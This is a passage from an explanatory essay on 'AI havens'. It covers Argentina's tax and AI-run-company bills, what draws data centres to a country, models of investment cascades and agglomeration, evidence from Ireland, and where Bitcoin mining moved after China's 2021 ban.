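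Critics have also questioned what the governance scores measure. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in *Growth and Governance* (2007) that the scores rely on the perceptions of businesspeople and experts, who tend to think better of a government whose economy has recently grown, as the havens' economies had. Nicholas Shaxson and John Christensen of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, went further in *The Finance Curse* (2013), arguing that a dominant offshore industry captures the politics of a small state, with Jersey as one of their main examples. In such a place the courts may enforce contracts and the law may rarely change to the industry's disadvantage, even though residents have little real say over the industry.

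These criticisms don't refute the correlation, but they change how to interpret it. Investors may want a government that is dependable towards them, not necessarily one that governs well in general. Dharmapala and Hines's evidence on American firms fits either interpretation. Differences in tax rates affected where these firms invested much more among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones. A badly governed country that cut its taxes would therefore lose revenue and attract little investment in return. The study of bank flows by Houston and colleagues suggested the same.

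An AI haven needs this kind of trust because, once a developer has built there, the government can raise taxes or add rules with less fear of losing the project. Investors foresee this and ask for guarantees in advance. The government has somewhat less leverage over a data centre than over a mine, because chips make up much of a data centre's cost and go out of date within a few years. The owner can decline to replace them, so the government has to keep the owner reasonably content.

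Investors want weak rules from a state that keeps its promises, but a democracy would find it harder to keep a promise not to regulate a dangerous technology than a promise of low taxes. Few residents of a tax haven object to low taxes on foreigners, so an accountable government can keep them low for decades. Residents of an AI haven might well object to weak rules after an accident there or a frightening incident elsewhere, and their government would then come under pressure to regulate. A government that could ignore its voters might resist that pressure, but it might also ignore its contracts.

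### Argentina's bid

Argentina is the clearest case so far of a country advertising weak AI rules. Javier Milei, a libertarian economist who has been president since December 2023, set out the plan in the *Financial Times* in mid-2026. According to *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA* (Jaureguy, 2026), he wanted to attract AI firms by deregulating AI, cutting taxes and letting machines manage companies. In October he told the US Chamber of Commerce: "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence."

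Technology companies have at least listened to Argentina's pitch. The Associated Press obtained visitor logs showing that Milei and his aides had met the investor Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle (ABC News, *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven*, 2026). Crusoe, which helped build OpenAI's main data centre in Texas, sought talks with Argentine energy officials.

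#### The tax bill

The government's main legislative offer is a bill known as the Súper RIGI, which would cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other emerging industries. El Litoral's *El Senado busca el dictamen del super-Rigi* (2026) lists further benefits, including lower employer contributions, special treatment under currency rules and about 30 years of guaranteed stability.

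Argentina, with about 46 million people, is far larger than a typical tax haven, but the bill limits the low rate to industries that are new or do not yet exist in the country, so the treasury gives up almost no existing revenue. Cutting the rate for every company would be much riskier. Early studies cited by Dharmapala and Hines found that a 10% reduction in a tax rate is associated with about 6% more foreign investment. By that estimate, cutting the rate from 25% to 15%, a 40% reduction, would bring in 24% more investment, but revenue from foreign investors would still fall by about a quarter. Later estimates of the response are several times larger, and on the highest of them revenue would rise. Applying any of these estimates to so large a cut is crude, but they show why a government might prefer to limit the cut to new industries.

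The treasury could also wait years to collect its 15%. Under the bill, an owner could deduct 60% of the investment from taxable income in the first year and 20% in each of the next two, and could carry losses forward without limit. Suppose a $1 billion data centre earned $250 million a year before these deductions. The deductions would offset all its income for four years, and the owner would first owe tax for the fifth year, $37.5 million. By then the owner might be buying new chips, and if those qualified for the same deductions, the tax would be delayed again. In the early years Argentina would gain mainly from construction, energy sales and an inflow of foreign currency, which it badly needs given its history of crises.

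#### The companies without people

A separate bill from deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger would rewrite Argentine company law. It would create what Milei calls the "non-human corporation", a company run by AI agents or robots. Such a company could sign contracts and own assets, and would not need human shareholders.

The draft kept more human liability than the name suggests. Its most autonomous form is modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs on rules recorded on a blockchain. According to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), even this form would need a human legal representative for any act requiring a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That wording does not obviously cover harm the company does years later, which is what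 people worry about.

In August the government retreated further. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, said a new version would make a person responsible for each automated company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that this would rule out a fully automated company. But that person could be a legal person, meaning another company, as long as it was competent to control the automated systems. If that company had few assets, anyone the AI harmed might win in court but collect very little.

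The companies bill probably matters little to a frontier developer. A laboratory with thousands of employees already has a legal form, and training a model doesn't require a company without people. The bill would be more useful to someone who wanted to let agents trade or offer services without close human supervision. Such a business could register in Argentina and run its agents on computers anywhere, much as a shipowner registers a ship in Liberia and operates it elsewhere. The tax bill, by contrast, rewards firms for putting physical assets in the country.

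Milei also promised AI companies "limited liability", tax benefits and deregulation during a visit to New York in September, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026). Limiting liability shifts the cost of an accident from the firm to its victims. An Argentine law could reliably limit liability only for claims in Argentine courts. A victim in Ohio could still try to sue the developer in the United States, where a large developer would have most of its assets.

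#### The critics

In ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, legal experts called the companies bill an unprecedented leap into the void and said it would make Argentina a laboratory of artificial impunity. Much of the opposition in the Senate was less about AI. At a hearing described in La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026), officials from La Pampa and La Rioja objected that the bill would intrude on provincial powers. One lawyer asked the Senate to reject it and update the existing law instead. Others supported the bill, including Carlos Molina Sandoval, who expected it to settle company disputes faster and more cheaply.

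Critics of the tax bill mostly ask what Argentines would get out of it. Data centres employ few people, and the bill would not require owners to reserve computing capacity for local use or disclose their energy and water use. Alan Rocha Varsanyi, of the environmental group Observatorio Petrolero Sur, expects companies such as OpenAI to export the computing wherever they need it. iProfesional's *Regimen para data centers en Argentina genero polémica y preocupa a ambientalistas* (2026) reported concern that the scheme would give data centres priority access to strategic resources.

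Some of the government's allies have asked for conditions too. According to M24Digital's *Súper RIGI* (2026), they wanted the bill's requirement to spend 20% on local suppliers to apply specifically to goods made in Argentina. Provincial governors wanted large data centres to generate their own electricity so that households would not have to compete with them for power. The government accepted changes on both subjects. Argentina was therefore adding conditions for data centres before it had attracted many, although these conditions protect local industry and electricity supply and do not address model safety.

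#### Where the bills stand

The lower house passed the Súper RIGI by 130 votes to 106, with 7 abstentions, according to Los Andes' *El Súper RIGI ya tiene media sanción*. The government hoped for a Senate vote on 10 September but was still waiting in November. By the end of that month the bill was out of committee, and senators were considering a session on 17 December, according to El Diario de La Pampa's *Extraordinarias* (2026). Even if the Senate approves the bill, the lower house has to vote again because it has been changed, as Lucero Torres (2026) pointed out in *El oficialismo acepta cambios al Súper RIGI para obtener el dictamen*.

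The companies bill is further behind. The Senate revived it in August after a long delay, but Política Argentina's *La mesa política definió el cronograma de sesiones extraordinarias para diciembre* (2026) does not list it on the agenda for December's extraordinary sessions. In those sessions Congress can debate only what the president has put before it, so the bill will probably have to wait until 2027.

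Milei's promise not to regulate AI does not depend on either bill. Argentina had no law on frontier models to repeal, so he could keep the promise by doing nothing. A successor could also drop it without repealing anything, and the next presidential election is due in October 2027, before a large data centre begun today is likely to have paid for itself.

The 30-year guarantee is meant to solve this problem, but its value depends on later governments honouring it. Argentina defaulted on foreign debt in 2001, 2014 and 2020. In 2012 it expropriated a controlling stake in the oil company YPF from Repsol, its Spanish owner. YPF is a leading producer in Vaca Muerta, the shale field whose gas is now part of the offer to AI companies. Because of this history, investors may want a higher return before they build there, which would offset some of the tax saving. Investors would more readily trust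 a country with Portugal's reputation, so it could offer them less.

#### Projects without customers

Companies have so far planned more data centres in Argentina than they have built. Green Capital, a Polish renewable energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia to lease to large technology firms, but had no customer as of early November. Pampa Energía, one of Argentina's largest power companies, wants to supply gas-fired electricity to a data centre near Vaca Muerta and is looking for someone to develop it. OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent in October 2025 for a Patagonian data centre costing up to $25 billion, but a letter of intent does not oblige anyone to build.

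In each of these plans, an energy or infrastructure company hopes to attract a large buyer of computing. One well-known customer could change how other firms see the country, but for now the sponsors must persuade lenders without one.

### Whether weak rules or cheap power attract developers

The people promoting these projects talk mostly about energy and space. Marta Zlotkowska of Green Capital said her company had compared sites around the world and that Patagonia "came out on top in every category". She described a fight over grid access in crowded parts of Europe and the United States. Rubén Etcheverry, an official in Neuquén, the province where Vaca Muerta lies, also pointed to energy shortages and rising costs. Patagonia also has strong winds, a cold climate that helps cool the machines, and few neighbours to complain about noise.

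If Patagonia is as good a site as its promoters think, Argentina could demand higher taxes and stricter rules, just as a country with unusually good mines can tax companies that cannot find the same ore elsewhere. The government may be offering low tax and weak rules because it suspects that the site is not good enough to make up for the country's reputation, which seems a fair judgement.

Argentina also trails its neighbours in competing to become the region's data centre hub, the Associated Press reported. Those neighbours advertise cheap land, renewable power and fibre-optic connections to the United States. Two of them have considered fairly strict AI laws. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with European-style risk categories in December 2024, and Chile's government proposed one that year. If weak AI rules were the main attraction, Argentina should have had an advantage over both. This is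 only modest evidence against that idea, because companies choose sites years ahead and Milei's pledge is recent.

The Gulf states have attracted larger commitments with energy and capital. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would run. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, a company it launched the same month to build data centres and AI products. A Gulf government can put its own money into a project, so the developer has less to raise elsewhere. Argentina is short of capital and has to offer tax cuts instead. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has also bought a stake in OpenAI, which gives the emirate a share in any success and perhaps some influence.

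The United Arab Emirates has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and weak rules may have helped it a little in attracting AI investment. But well over a hundred countries have no law aimed at frontier models, so none of them can demand much from developers in return for weak rules. Sites with a gigawatt of electricity available soon are much rarer, and so are governments that can invest billions of dollars.

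Austria's bid for AI laboratories, which Toma described, relies on stable law instead. Austria cannot repeal the AI Act on its own, so the main rules for developers there do not depend on the next national election. Argentina can offer weaker rules because no higher authority binds it, but that also means nothing outside the country guarantees they will stay weak. Austria is short of compute, however, so a laboratory might put researchers in Vienna and train its models elsewhere. Austria would then gain skilled jobs and income tax but not the data centres.

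Under the rules of December 2026, companies are drawn mainly by cheap power, available land and capital. Rules on data centres matter more to them than rules on models. A company facing local opposition or a moratorium at home benefits from a place where it can build quickly and does not have to publish its water use. For now, Argentina is better described as a possible haven from limits on construction, with a tax incentive, than as a haven from AI safety law.

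This would change if the major economies banned some kind of AI development, because legal permission would become scarce and a country could attract developers by offering it. But every country outside the ban could offer the same permission, so developers would again compare power supplies, capital and governments' records. Abu Dhabi would probably beat Patagonia on these. Its weakness would be its reliance on advanced American chips, which it can import only under US licence, but Argentina would need the same chips.

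## How early success draws further investment

Argentina's data centre projects still lack a well-known first customer. Such a customer could attract others in four ways. Investors may treat its success as evidence that other firms can succeed there. The firm may spend its profits on expanding there. Suppliers and skilled workers may gather around it, which lowers costs for the next firm. The government may come to depend on the industry and so become unwilling to restrict it.

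Investors can put money into a haven within months of hearing about a success and can withdraw it as quickly after bad news. Suppliers, a workforce and political ties take years to build and are much harder to undo. A haven that has grown only because investors are excited about it is therefore easier to stop than one of the same size with an established industry.

### Success as evidence

Investors don't know whether an untried haven is viable, meaning that a project there can get power and chips, keep its legal permission and sell what it makes. Suppose they give a new haven a 10% chance of being viable. A project there would earn a profit of three times the investment if the haven is viable and lose the whole investment if it isn't. Investors would stay away, because they need a 25% chance of viability to break even.

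Now someone builds there anyway and has an early success, such as a data centre that opens on time with a paying customer. Viable havens show an early success 60% of the time and others 10% of the time, through luck or a large subsidy. Out of 100 new havens, 10 would be viable, and 6 of those would show a success. So would 9 of the 90 that are not viable. The chance that a successful haven is viable is then

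6 ÷ (6 + 9) = 40%

This estimate is above 25%, so investors who had stayed away now invest. A second success raises the estimate to 80% if it is independent of the first. If two data centres open on time because the same state power company favoured both, they should count as little more than one success.

A haven with one success still has only a 40% chance of being viable, so it is probably a bad place to build. Lucky successes also become more common as more havens try. Among ten havens that are not viable, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An investor who was already watching a particular haven when it succeeded is right to raise the estimate for that haven to 40%. Someone who hears only that at least one of ten havens has succeeded learns much less about havens in general. If the ten are either all viable or all not, perhaps because the same foreign government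 decides whether any of them can sell its models, the news raises the estimate from 10% to only about 15%. The same applies when a government has ten projects and publicises the one that worked.

Somebody has to invest while the estimate is still 10%. It could be the host government or a developer with more to gain than other investors. The developer in the earlier example, who spent $1 billion to move a banned project worth $20 billion, would break even with only a 5% chance that the haven was viable.

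### When investors copy one another

Investors also learn from each other's decisions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another and can see what earlier people did but not what they knew. At some point the earlier choices outweigh anything a newcomer could find out privately, so it becomes sensible to copy them. Once this information cascade starts, nobody's choice reveals anything new, so the next person has the same reason to copy.

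In their simplest version, an option is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person gets a private signal that is right with probability p, which is more than half. The first person follows the signal. The second does the same if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both adopt the option, the third adopts it even with an unfavourable signal, and so does everyone afterwards. If both reject it, everyone rejects it. The chance that the crowd ends up making the right choice is

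p(1 + p) ÷ 2(1 − p + p²)

If each investor's own information is right 70% of the time, a thousand investors who copy one another will be right about 75% of the time, which is hardly better than one investor acting alone. If they pooled their information instead, they would almost certainly be right.

The haven example works similarly if each investor commissions a private report that is right 60% of the time. Before any success, even a favourable report raises the estimate only from 10% to 14%, so nobody invests. After one success, an unfavourable report lowers the estimate only from 40% to 31%, so everyone invests regardless of what their report says. Fifty more investors would therefore add no evidence that the haven was viable. If a second project then visibly failed, the estimate would fall to 23%, and new investors would rely on their own reports again.

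That fragility distinguishes a cascade from most other reasons for doing what others do. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that public information weaker than one person's private signal can end a cascade, however many people have joined it. By contrast, when people gain directly from each other's presence, the pattern becomes harder to break as more of them join.

Occasional public information also makes crowds much better at choosing. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private signals are right 75% of the time, the crowd settles on a good option 81% of the time. One public signal per thousand people, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten per thousand raise it to 98%. Regular independent reports on a haven's projects might therefore save investors a lot of money, but a government with disappointing projects would have little reason to publish them.

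A cascade can start with a single decision if the first investor is known to be better informed than the rest. A leading AI laboratory would therefore be a valuable first tenant, because other firms would assume that it had checked the power supply and the contracts. An endorsement is weaker evidence than an investment, particularly when it comes from someone with something to sell. Cyprus Mail's *NVIDIA chief backs Kazakhstan’s ambition to export AI computing* (2026) reported in October that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had backed Kazakhstan's ambition to export AI computing, but Kazakhstan is a potential customer of his company.

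### Profits reinvested

A firm that makes money in a haven can use its profits to expand there without persuading outside investors. Its managers already know how the courts and the power company behave, so they may accept a much lower return than an outsider would demand. This advantage matters most in a country that investors distrust.

Growth from profits alone is slow, however. The $1 billion data centre in the Argentine tax example earned $250 million a year before deductions. Chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If the equipment lasts five years, the owner has to set aside $160 million a year to replace it. That leaves $90 million, or 9% of the original investment. Even an owner who paid no tax and spent every remaining dollar on new capacity would take about eight years to double the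 site.

AI developers have expanded before profits could pay for it. Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that Anthropic made an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. It still raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. In the first half of 2026, it had about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending. According to Tully, it had $630 billion in computing contracts and could not cancel 70% of them by value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total nearer $800 billion.

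At its cash flow in early 2026, Anthropic would need about 64 years to pay for the contracts it can't cancel. This is not a forecast, since its revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year, but it shows how much the spending depends on money the company has yet to earn or raise. A developer in a haven would probably be in the same position. Its growth would depend mainly on whether outside investors remained confident in it, and reinvested profits would matter only later. It could also spend profits made in the haven elsewhere, such as on a data centre in Texas.

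### Suppliers, workers and the order of arrival

Firms in the same industry often gain from being close together, which economists call agglomeration. Workers can change employers without moving house, specialised suppliers have enough customers nearby to stay in business, and ideas spread between firms.

An AI haven would get some of these gains more easily than others. A second data centre can hire the electricians and cooling contractors who worked on the first, and perhaps share its power line. But a data centre has few permanent staff, and the people training models in it may be in another country, so it does little to spread research ideas locally. *Tech Clusters* (Kerr and Robert-Nicoud, 2020) describes places like Silicon Valley as central to modern innovation. To become such a place, a haven would need laboratories as well as data centres.

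In *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (1990), the economist Brian Arthur modeled when agglomeration would bring a whole industry to one place. Firms in the model have different location preferences, arrive in random order, and are attracted by firms already present. If that attraction grows without limit, one location is certain to get the whole industry. Which location depends partly on natural advantages and partly on which firms happened to arrive first.

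In a simple hypothetical case, firms arrive one at a time and choose between two havens. If both were empty, half the firms would prefer the northern haven by one point and half the southern haven by one point. Each firm already in a haven adds a quarter of a point to its appeal. Once the northern haven leads by five firms, its advantage of 1.25 points outweighs any firm's preference for the south, so every new firm goes north. One haven will eventually gain such a lead by chance, just as a long series of coin tosses will eventually produce five more of one side than the other.

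The result can change if a haven's appeal has a limit. Suppose the appeal stops rising once a haven has eight firms, because the local grid is full. The northern haven still wins if it reaches eight while the southern one has only three. But if both reach five, neither can lead by enough to attract firms that prefer the other, and they share the industry. Arthur proved that both outcomes are possible in general when the gains from agglomeration have an upper limit.

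Electricity and land probably do set such a limit for data centres, so several AI havens could exist at once, and closing the largest would leave the others operating. The order of arrival also explains why a government might offer the first few firms far better terms than later ones. In the invented case, the first firms' choices can determine where all the others go, while the hundredth firm's choice has no effect.

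### Evidence from Ireland

Ireland offers some evidence that foreign investors follow earlier ones. A low tax rate, among other things, attracted manufacturers, and the number of American manufacturing firms there rose from 133 in 1973 to 324 in 1996. By the late 1990s Ireland hosted 20 of the top 25 American high-technology companies. In surveys, executives of newly arriving computer and pharmaceutical companies said the presence of other leading firms had strongly influenced them.

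Those executives may have chosen Ireland because they saw evidence that it was reliable, or because they wanted its workers and suppliers. In *Foreign Direct Investment, Agglomerations and Demonstration Effects* (2001), Barry, Görg and Strobl tried to separate the two motives using data on new American and British firms in 27 manufacturing sectors from 1986 to 1996. For each sector, they estimated how far research activity, job turnover and local purchasing could explain the number of foreign firms already there. They attributed the explained part to agglomeration and the rest to a "demonstration effect", in which earlier firms show newcomers that the country is a safe choice. They then tested whether each part predicted new arrivals, allowing for labour costs and the industries in which Ireland was already strong.

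Agglomeration and the demonstration effect both predicted the arrival of American firms in Ireland. For each additional foreign firm that the researchers attributed to agglomeration, about 3.7% more American firms arrived in the sector per year, compared with about 2% for each one attributed to the demonstration effect. In high-technology sectors, the figures were 3.7% and 0.7%. British firms responded more consistently to the demonstration effect than to agglomeration, which seemed to matter only in low-technology sectors. The total number of British firms in Ireland nevertheless fell from 319 to 146 between 1973 and 1996.

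The study is good evidence that foreign firms tend to go where others have gone, but the division between the two motives is much less certain. The three measures of agglomeration explained only about a fifth of the variation in the number of foreign firms. The "demonstration effect" is everything left over, so it may include other, unmeasured attractions, as Barry and colleagues acknowledged. They also measured the effect by number of employees, reasoning that a large "flagship" investor sends a stronger signal than a small one, and reached similar conclusions for American firms.

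If the high-technology result carries over to AI, attracting a well-known developer would help a haven less than its government hopes unless suppliers and workers followed. Ireland also differed from a regulatory haven in that firms could sell what they made there to the rest of Europe, whereas the home state of a developer escaping a ban may refuse to buy its products.

### The tipping point

Agglomeration can make a haven unprofitable when it is small and profitable when it is large. For an illustration with invented numbers, let K be the capital already in the haven, in billions of dollars. The return on investing there, in percentage points a year above what investors could earn elsewhere, is

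return = −2 + 3K − 0.5K²

The −2 represents the drawbacks of an untried place, such as unfamiliar courts and a lack of suppliers. The next term is the gain from agglomeration, which adds 3 points for each billion dollars already invested there. The last term is the loss from crowding as electricity, land and skilled workers become scarce. Investment grows when the return is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

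The return is zero when K is about 0.76 and when it is about 5.24. A haven with less than about $0.76 billion loses money for its investors, who stop replacing equipment, and the haven shrinks until it disappears. Above that tipping point, each new investment makes the haven more attractive, until crowding cancels the gains and the haven settles near $5.24 billion.

Other states can change these figures by imposing a penalty, perhaps by taxing the haven's exports or restricting its chip supply. A 2-point penalty turns the −2 into −4, and a 3-point penalty turns it into −5.

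| Outside penalty | Tipping point | Highest possible return | Size at which the haven settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.76bn | 2.5 points | $5.24bn |
| 2 points | $2bn | 0.5 points | $4bn |
| 3 points | None | −0.5 points | It never grows |

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on when it comes. A haven with $1 billion of capital would grow to more than five times that size if left alone, but a 2-point penalty would put it below the tipping point, and it would disappear. A mature haven of $5.24 billion would lose less than a quarter of its capital under the same penalty. A 3-point penalty would eventually close a haven of any size, but other states would have to keep it in place until the haven's capital fell below $0.76 billion. If they lifted it sooner, the haven would grow back.

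The host government could cancel the initial drawbacks with a subsidy worth 2 points, so that even a very small investment would grow. It could withdraw the subsidy once investment in the haven passed $0.76 billion, and growth would continue.

The formula also complicates the earlier account of evidence, which treated a haven as either viable or not from the start. If a lucky success persuaded investors to put in $1 billion, the haven would pass its tipping point and become profitable for those who came later. The first investors' money would have made the haven viable, even though they were wrong to think it already was.

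A real haven would not follow the formula so neatly. Nobody can observe the tipping point in advance, and for frontier AI it could easily be tens of billions of dollars. Investors also look ahead, so they might invest together in a haven that is still unprofitable if they all expect it to grow, or avoid one that is doing well if they all expect a ban to end soon.

### A host that depends on the industry

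A government can close a small industry without much political damage. By 1998 foreign companies accounted for 47% of Ireland's manufacturing jobs, 82% of its net manufacturing output and 88% of its manufacturing exports, so no Irish government could treat their departure as minor. Data centres employ few people, so a country would depend on them in other ways. The treasury might come to rely on their taxes, and the power company might borrow to build plants that only the data centres could fully use.

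A government that depends on its AI industry is slower to tighten its rules, which is the usual worry about havens. Dependence also makes the government's promises easier to believe, because it has less reason to change the terms if it would suffer badly when investors left. The more the industry has invested, the safer the next investment looks, even if the law offers no new guarantee.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI industries have this effect on the rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared the policies of twenty jurisdictions outside the leading group. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted the most demanding obligations, and three of the four were in the lower half of the study's overall ranking. Places with more developed AI industries preferred voluntary approaches. The study explicitly leaves open whether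 jurisdictions with larger industries generally have weaker rules. Even if they do, the industry might have lobbied for those rules or come because of them, and a comparison at one point in time cannot distinguish the two.

A host that depends on an industry may still have power over it. Baldwin and Krugman (2002), in *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization*, argue that a country with an established industry can tax it more heavily than rival countries would, because firms that left would lose the benefit of being near one another. The government can take part of this benefit, which they call an agglomeration rent, without driving firms out.

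They support the argument with figures from Western Europe between 1965 and 2000. Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries consistently collected more corporate tax, relative to the size of their economies, than Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain did. The gap widened until the mid-1980s even though trade barriers were falling, and then narrowed mainly because the poorer countries' tax take rose. This does not look like a race to the bottom, in which states keep weakening their terms to avoid losing business. Tax revenue is a crude measure, though, because it also rises when companies become more profitable. A more careful measure, the tax on new investment averaged across 16 rich countries, rose until the late 1980s and then fell.

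Forslid, in *Tax competition and agglomeration*, notes that several studies find that existing agglomeration softens tax competition. A new haven lacks this protection and may have to undercut every other jurisdiction to attract its first firms.

In the tipping-point example, a tax that costs investors 2 points has the same effect as an outside penalty of 2 points. The mature haven shrinks to $4 billion but survives. A tax of about 2.3 points would raise the most revenue, roughly $84 million a year. If the tax exceeded 2.5 points, the industry would gradually leave, and cutting the tax again would not bring it back if the capital had already fallen below $0.76 billion. Baldwin and Krugman also warn that a departure may be irreversible because it removes the reason for others to stay.

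A safety rule that raised costs would work the same way. A mature AI haven could therefore probably regulate models to some extent without driving companies away, and might even welcome rules that reassured its customers. Its government might still refuse to regulate, because it could not know how much the industry would tolerate, and companies would have an incentive to claim they were about to leave.

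### What differs for AI

An AI laboratory can publish a model's test scores within weeks of training it, while its investors may wait years to learn whether the business is profitable. Success in a haven could therefore attract attention very quickly. But a high score is mostly evidence about the laboratory. It also shows that the host supplied enough chips and electricity for a training run, but not that the host will honour its contracts in ten years or that other countries will allow the model to be used. If havens that were not viable produced impressive models 40% of the time instead of 10%, one success would raise the estimated chance of viability in the earlier example from 10% to only 14%, and investors should stay away.

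A success may also have little to do with weak rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites preliminary evidence that places with a proactive approach to financial technology, including regulatory sandboxes, attracted more investment. Sandboxes let firms try out products under supervision, often with some of the usual requirements relaxed, so the finding is poor evidence for strict rules. It does suggest that investors value a regulator who engages with industry, which a haven with no AI regulator could not offer.

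Because models can be copied, the haven has a weaker hold on the industry. A developer could train a model in Patagonia and serve customers from data centres in other countries, so most of the later spending might happen elsewhere. Competitors may also catch up soon. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that leads in AI do not last. A haven that offered developers a head start would therefore have to keep providing new ones.

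Being able to copy a model also makes the first investment less risky. A mining company that loses its permit also loses the mine, but a developer can keep a copy of its model abroad and lose only the buildings and equipment. For this reason, a government with a poor record might find it somewhat easier to attract AI training than mining, but harder to keep it.

Growth is less gradual because AI projects are large. A single $1 billion data centre would exceed the $0.76 billion tipping point in the example without the penalty. A haven with only a few large tenants is also vulnerable to each tenant's decisions. Suppose three equal projects make up the $4 billion haven that survived the 2-point penalty. If two left, the remaining $1.33 billion would be below the $2 billion tipping point, and the haven would collapse. Without the penalty, $1.33 billion would be above the tipping point, and the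 haven would recover.

Long contracts make sudden departures less likely. A customer that has agreed to pay for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, as Anthropic has in many of its contracts, cannot withdraw its money because of one bad report. Bad news might stop new projects immediately while existing ones continue for years.

### What breaks the loop

An accident would probably affect all the channels at once. Investors would think less of the haven, and perhaps of similar places where nothing had gone wrong. Other governments might restrict imports from it. The host's voters could demand rules, and the industry would have the most influence over their government if it was already large.

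Power shortages affect investment by raising crowding costs. If these costs were twice as high in the example, the tipping point would rise from $0.76 billion to $1 billion, and investment in the haven would settle at $2 billion instead of $5.24 billion. A government could avoid shortages by building power stations early, but it would bear the loss if the data centres never came.

A new host government may tighten the rules or withdraw tax breaks, as investors in Argentina have reason to fear. The home state may also lift the restriction that drove firms away, which removes the haven's main advantage. A young haven might then lose its business quickly, while firms in an older one might stay for the suppliers and workers.

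Losing customers is especially serious for a regulatory haven because the home state may ban the product as well as its development, leaving the haven to find buyers elsewhere. Investors might fund a laboratory for some years on the basis of its research, but the data centre owners and their lenders would need paying customers.

No AI haven has yet completed the whole loop, from a restriction elsewhere to a host government unwilling to tighten its rules. Argentina is still waiting for its first success. Malaysia has come further in attracting data centres, and The Star's *AI economy* (2026) called investment there "phenomenal" in November despite new American rules on chips. The industry may now be large enough to withstand an outside penalty, or the rules may just not have had time to affect it yet.

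## Three restrictions and where the activity went

No completed AI haven exists to study, so the best evidence comes from other activities that one state restricted and others allowed. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, Singapore suspended the building of new data centres in 2019, and the United States limited public funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001. Mining resumed abroad within months. Data centres took years to build across the border, and probably little of the stem-cell research moved.

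### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers and compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger. The winner receives new coins. A miner's chance of winning is roughly its share of the hashrate, the network's combined computing power. Since the same amount of computing earns the same reward anywhere, miners look for the cheapest electricity. They need few staff and no local customers.

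China was the largest bitcoin mining country when its government banned mining in June 2021. *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (Channels TV, 2025) gives the official reasons as threats to financial stability and energy conservation. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports University of Cambridge estimates that China's share of the hashrate had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. A country's share also shrinks if its own mining grows more slowly than everyone else's, so the decline doesn't prove that miners were leaving before the ban.

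Chinese miners were well prepared to leave the country, however, because they were used to moving. Each year many took their machines to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydroelectric power there was cheap. During 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while the share of Xinjiang, where most power came from coal, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

The Bitcoin network lost 38% of its hashrate in June 2021. According to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021), mining traceable to mainland China dropped to practically zero, and a 20% rebound in July and August suggested that some Chinese machines were already running abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the low point at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses a second, on 27 June. By 21 December, about six months later, the network had reached 194 EH/s, almost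 its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

The table gives each country's estimated share of the world's hashrate. The last row comes from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), which uses different data, so small differences from the Cambridge figures mean little.

| Date | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
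| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | about 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% |

#### How reliable the estimates are

A small miner working alone might wait years to win, so most join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards. Four pools, with about 37% of the world's hashrate in 2021, told the Cambridge researchers where their members' computers appeared to be. The researchers used this sample to estimate how the whole network was distributed geographically.

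A miner can disguise its location by routing its connection through another country. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9% of the world's mining, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either. By January 2022 their combined share had fallen to 5%.

China's figures were the least reliable. Its estimated share went from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September, and nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had carried on in secret, first hiding behind foreign connections and later feeling safe enough to use Chinese ones. Some of the gains that other countries seemed to make by August may therefore have come from miners still in China.

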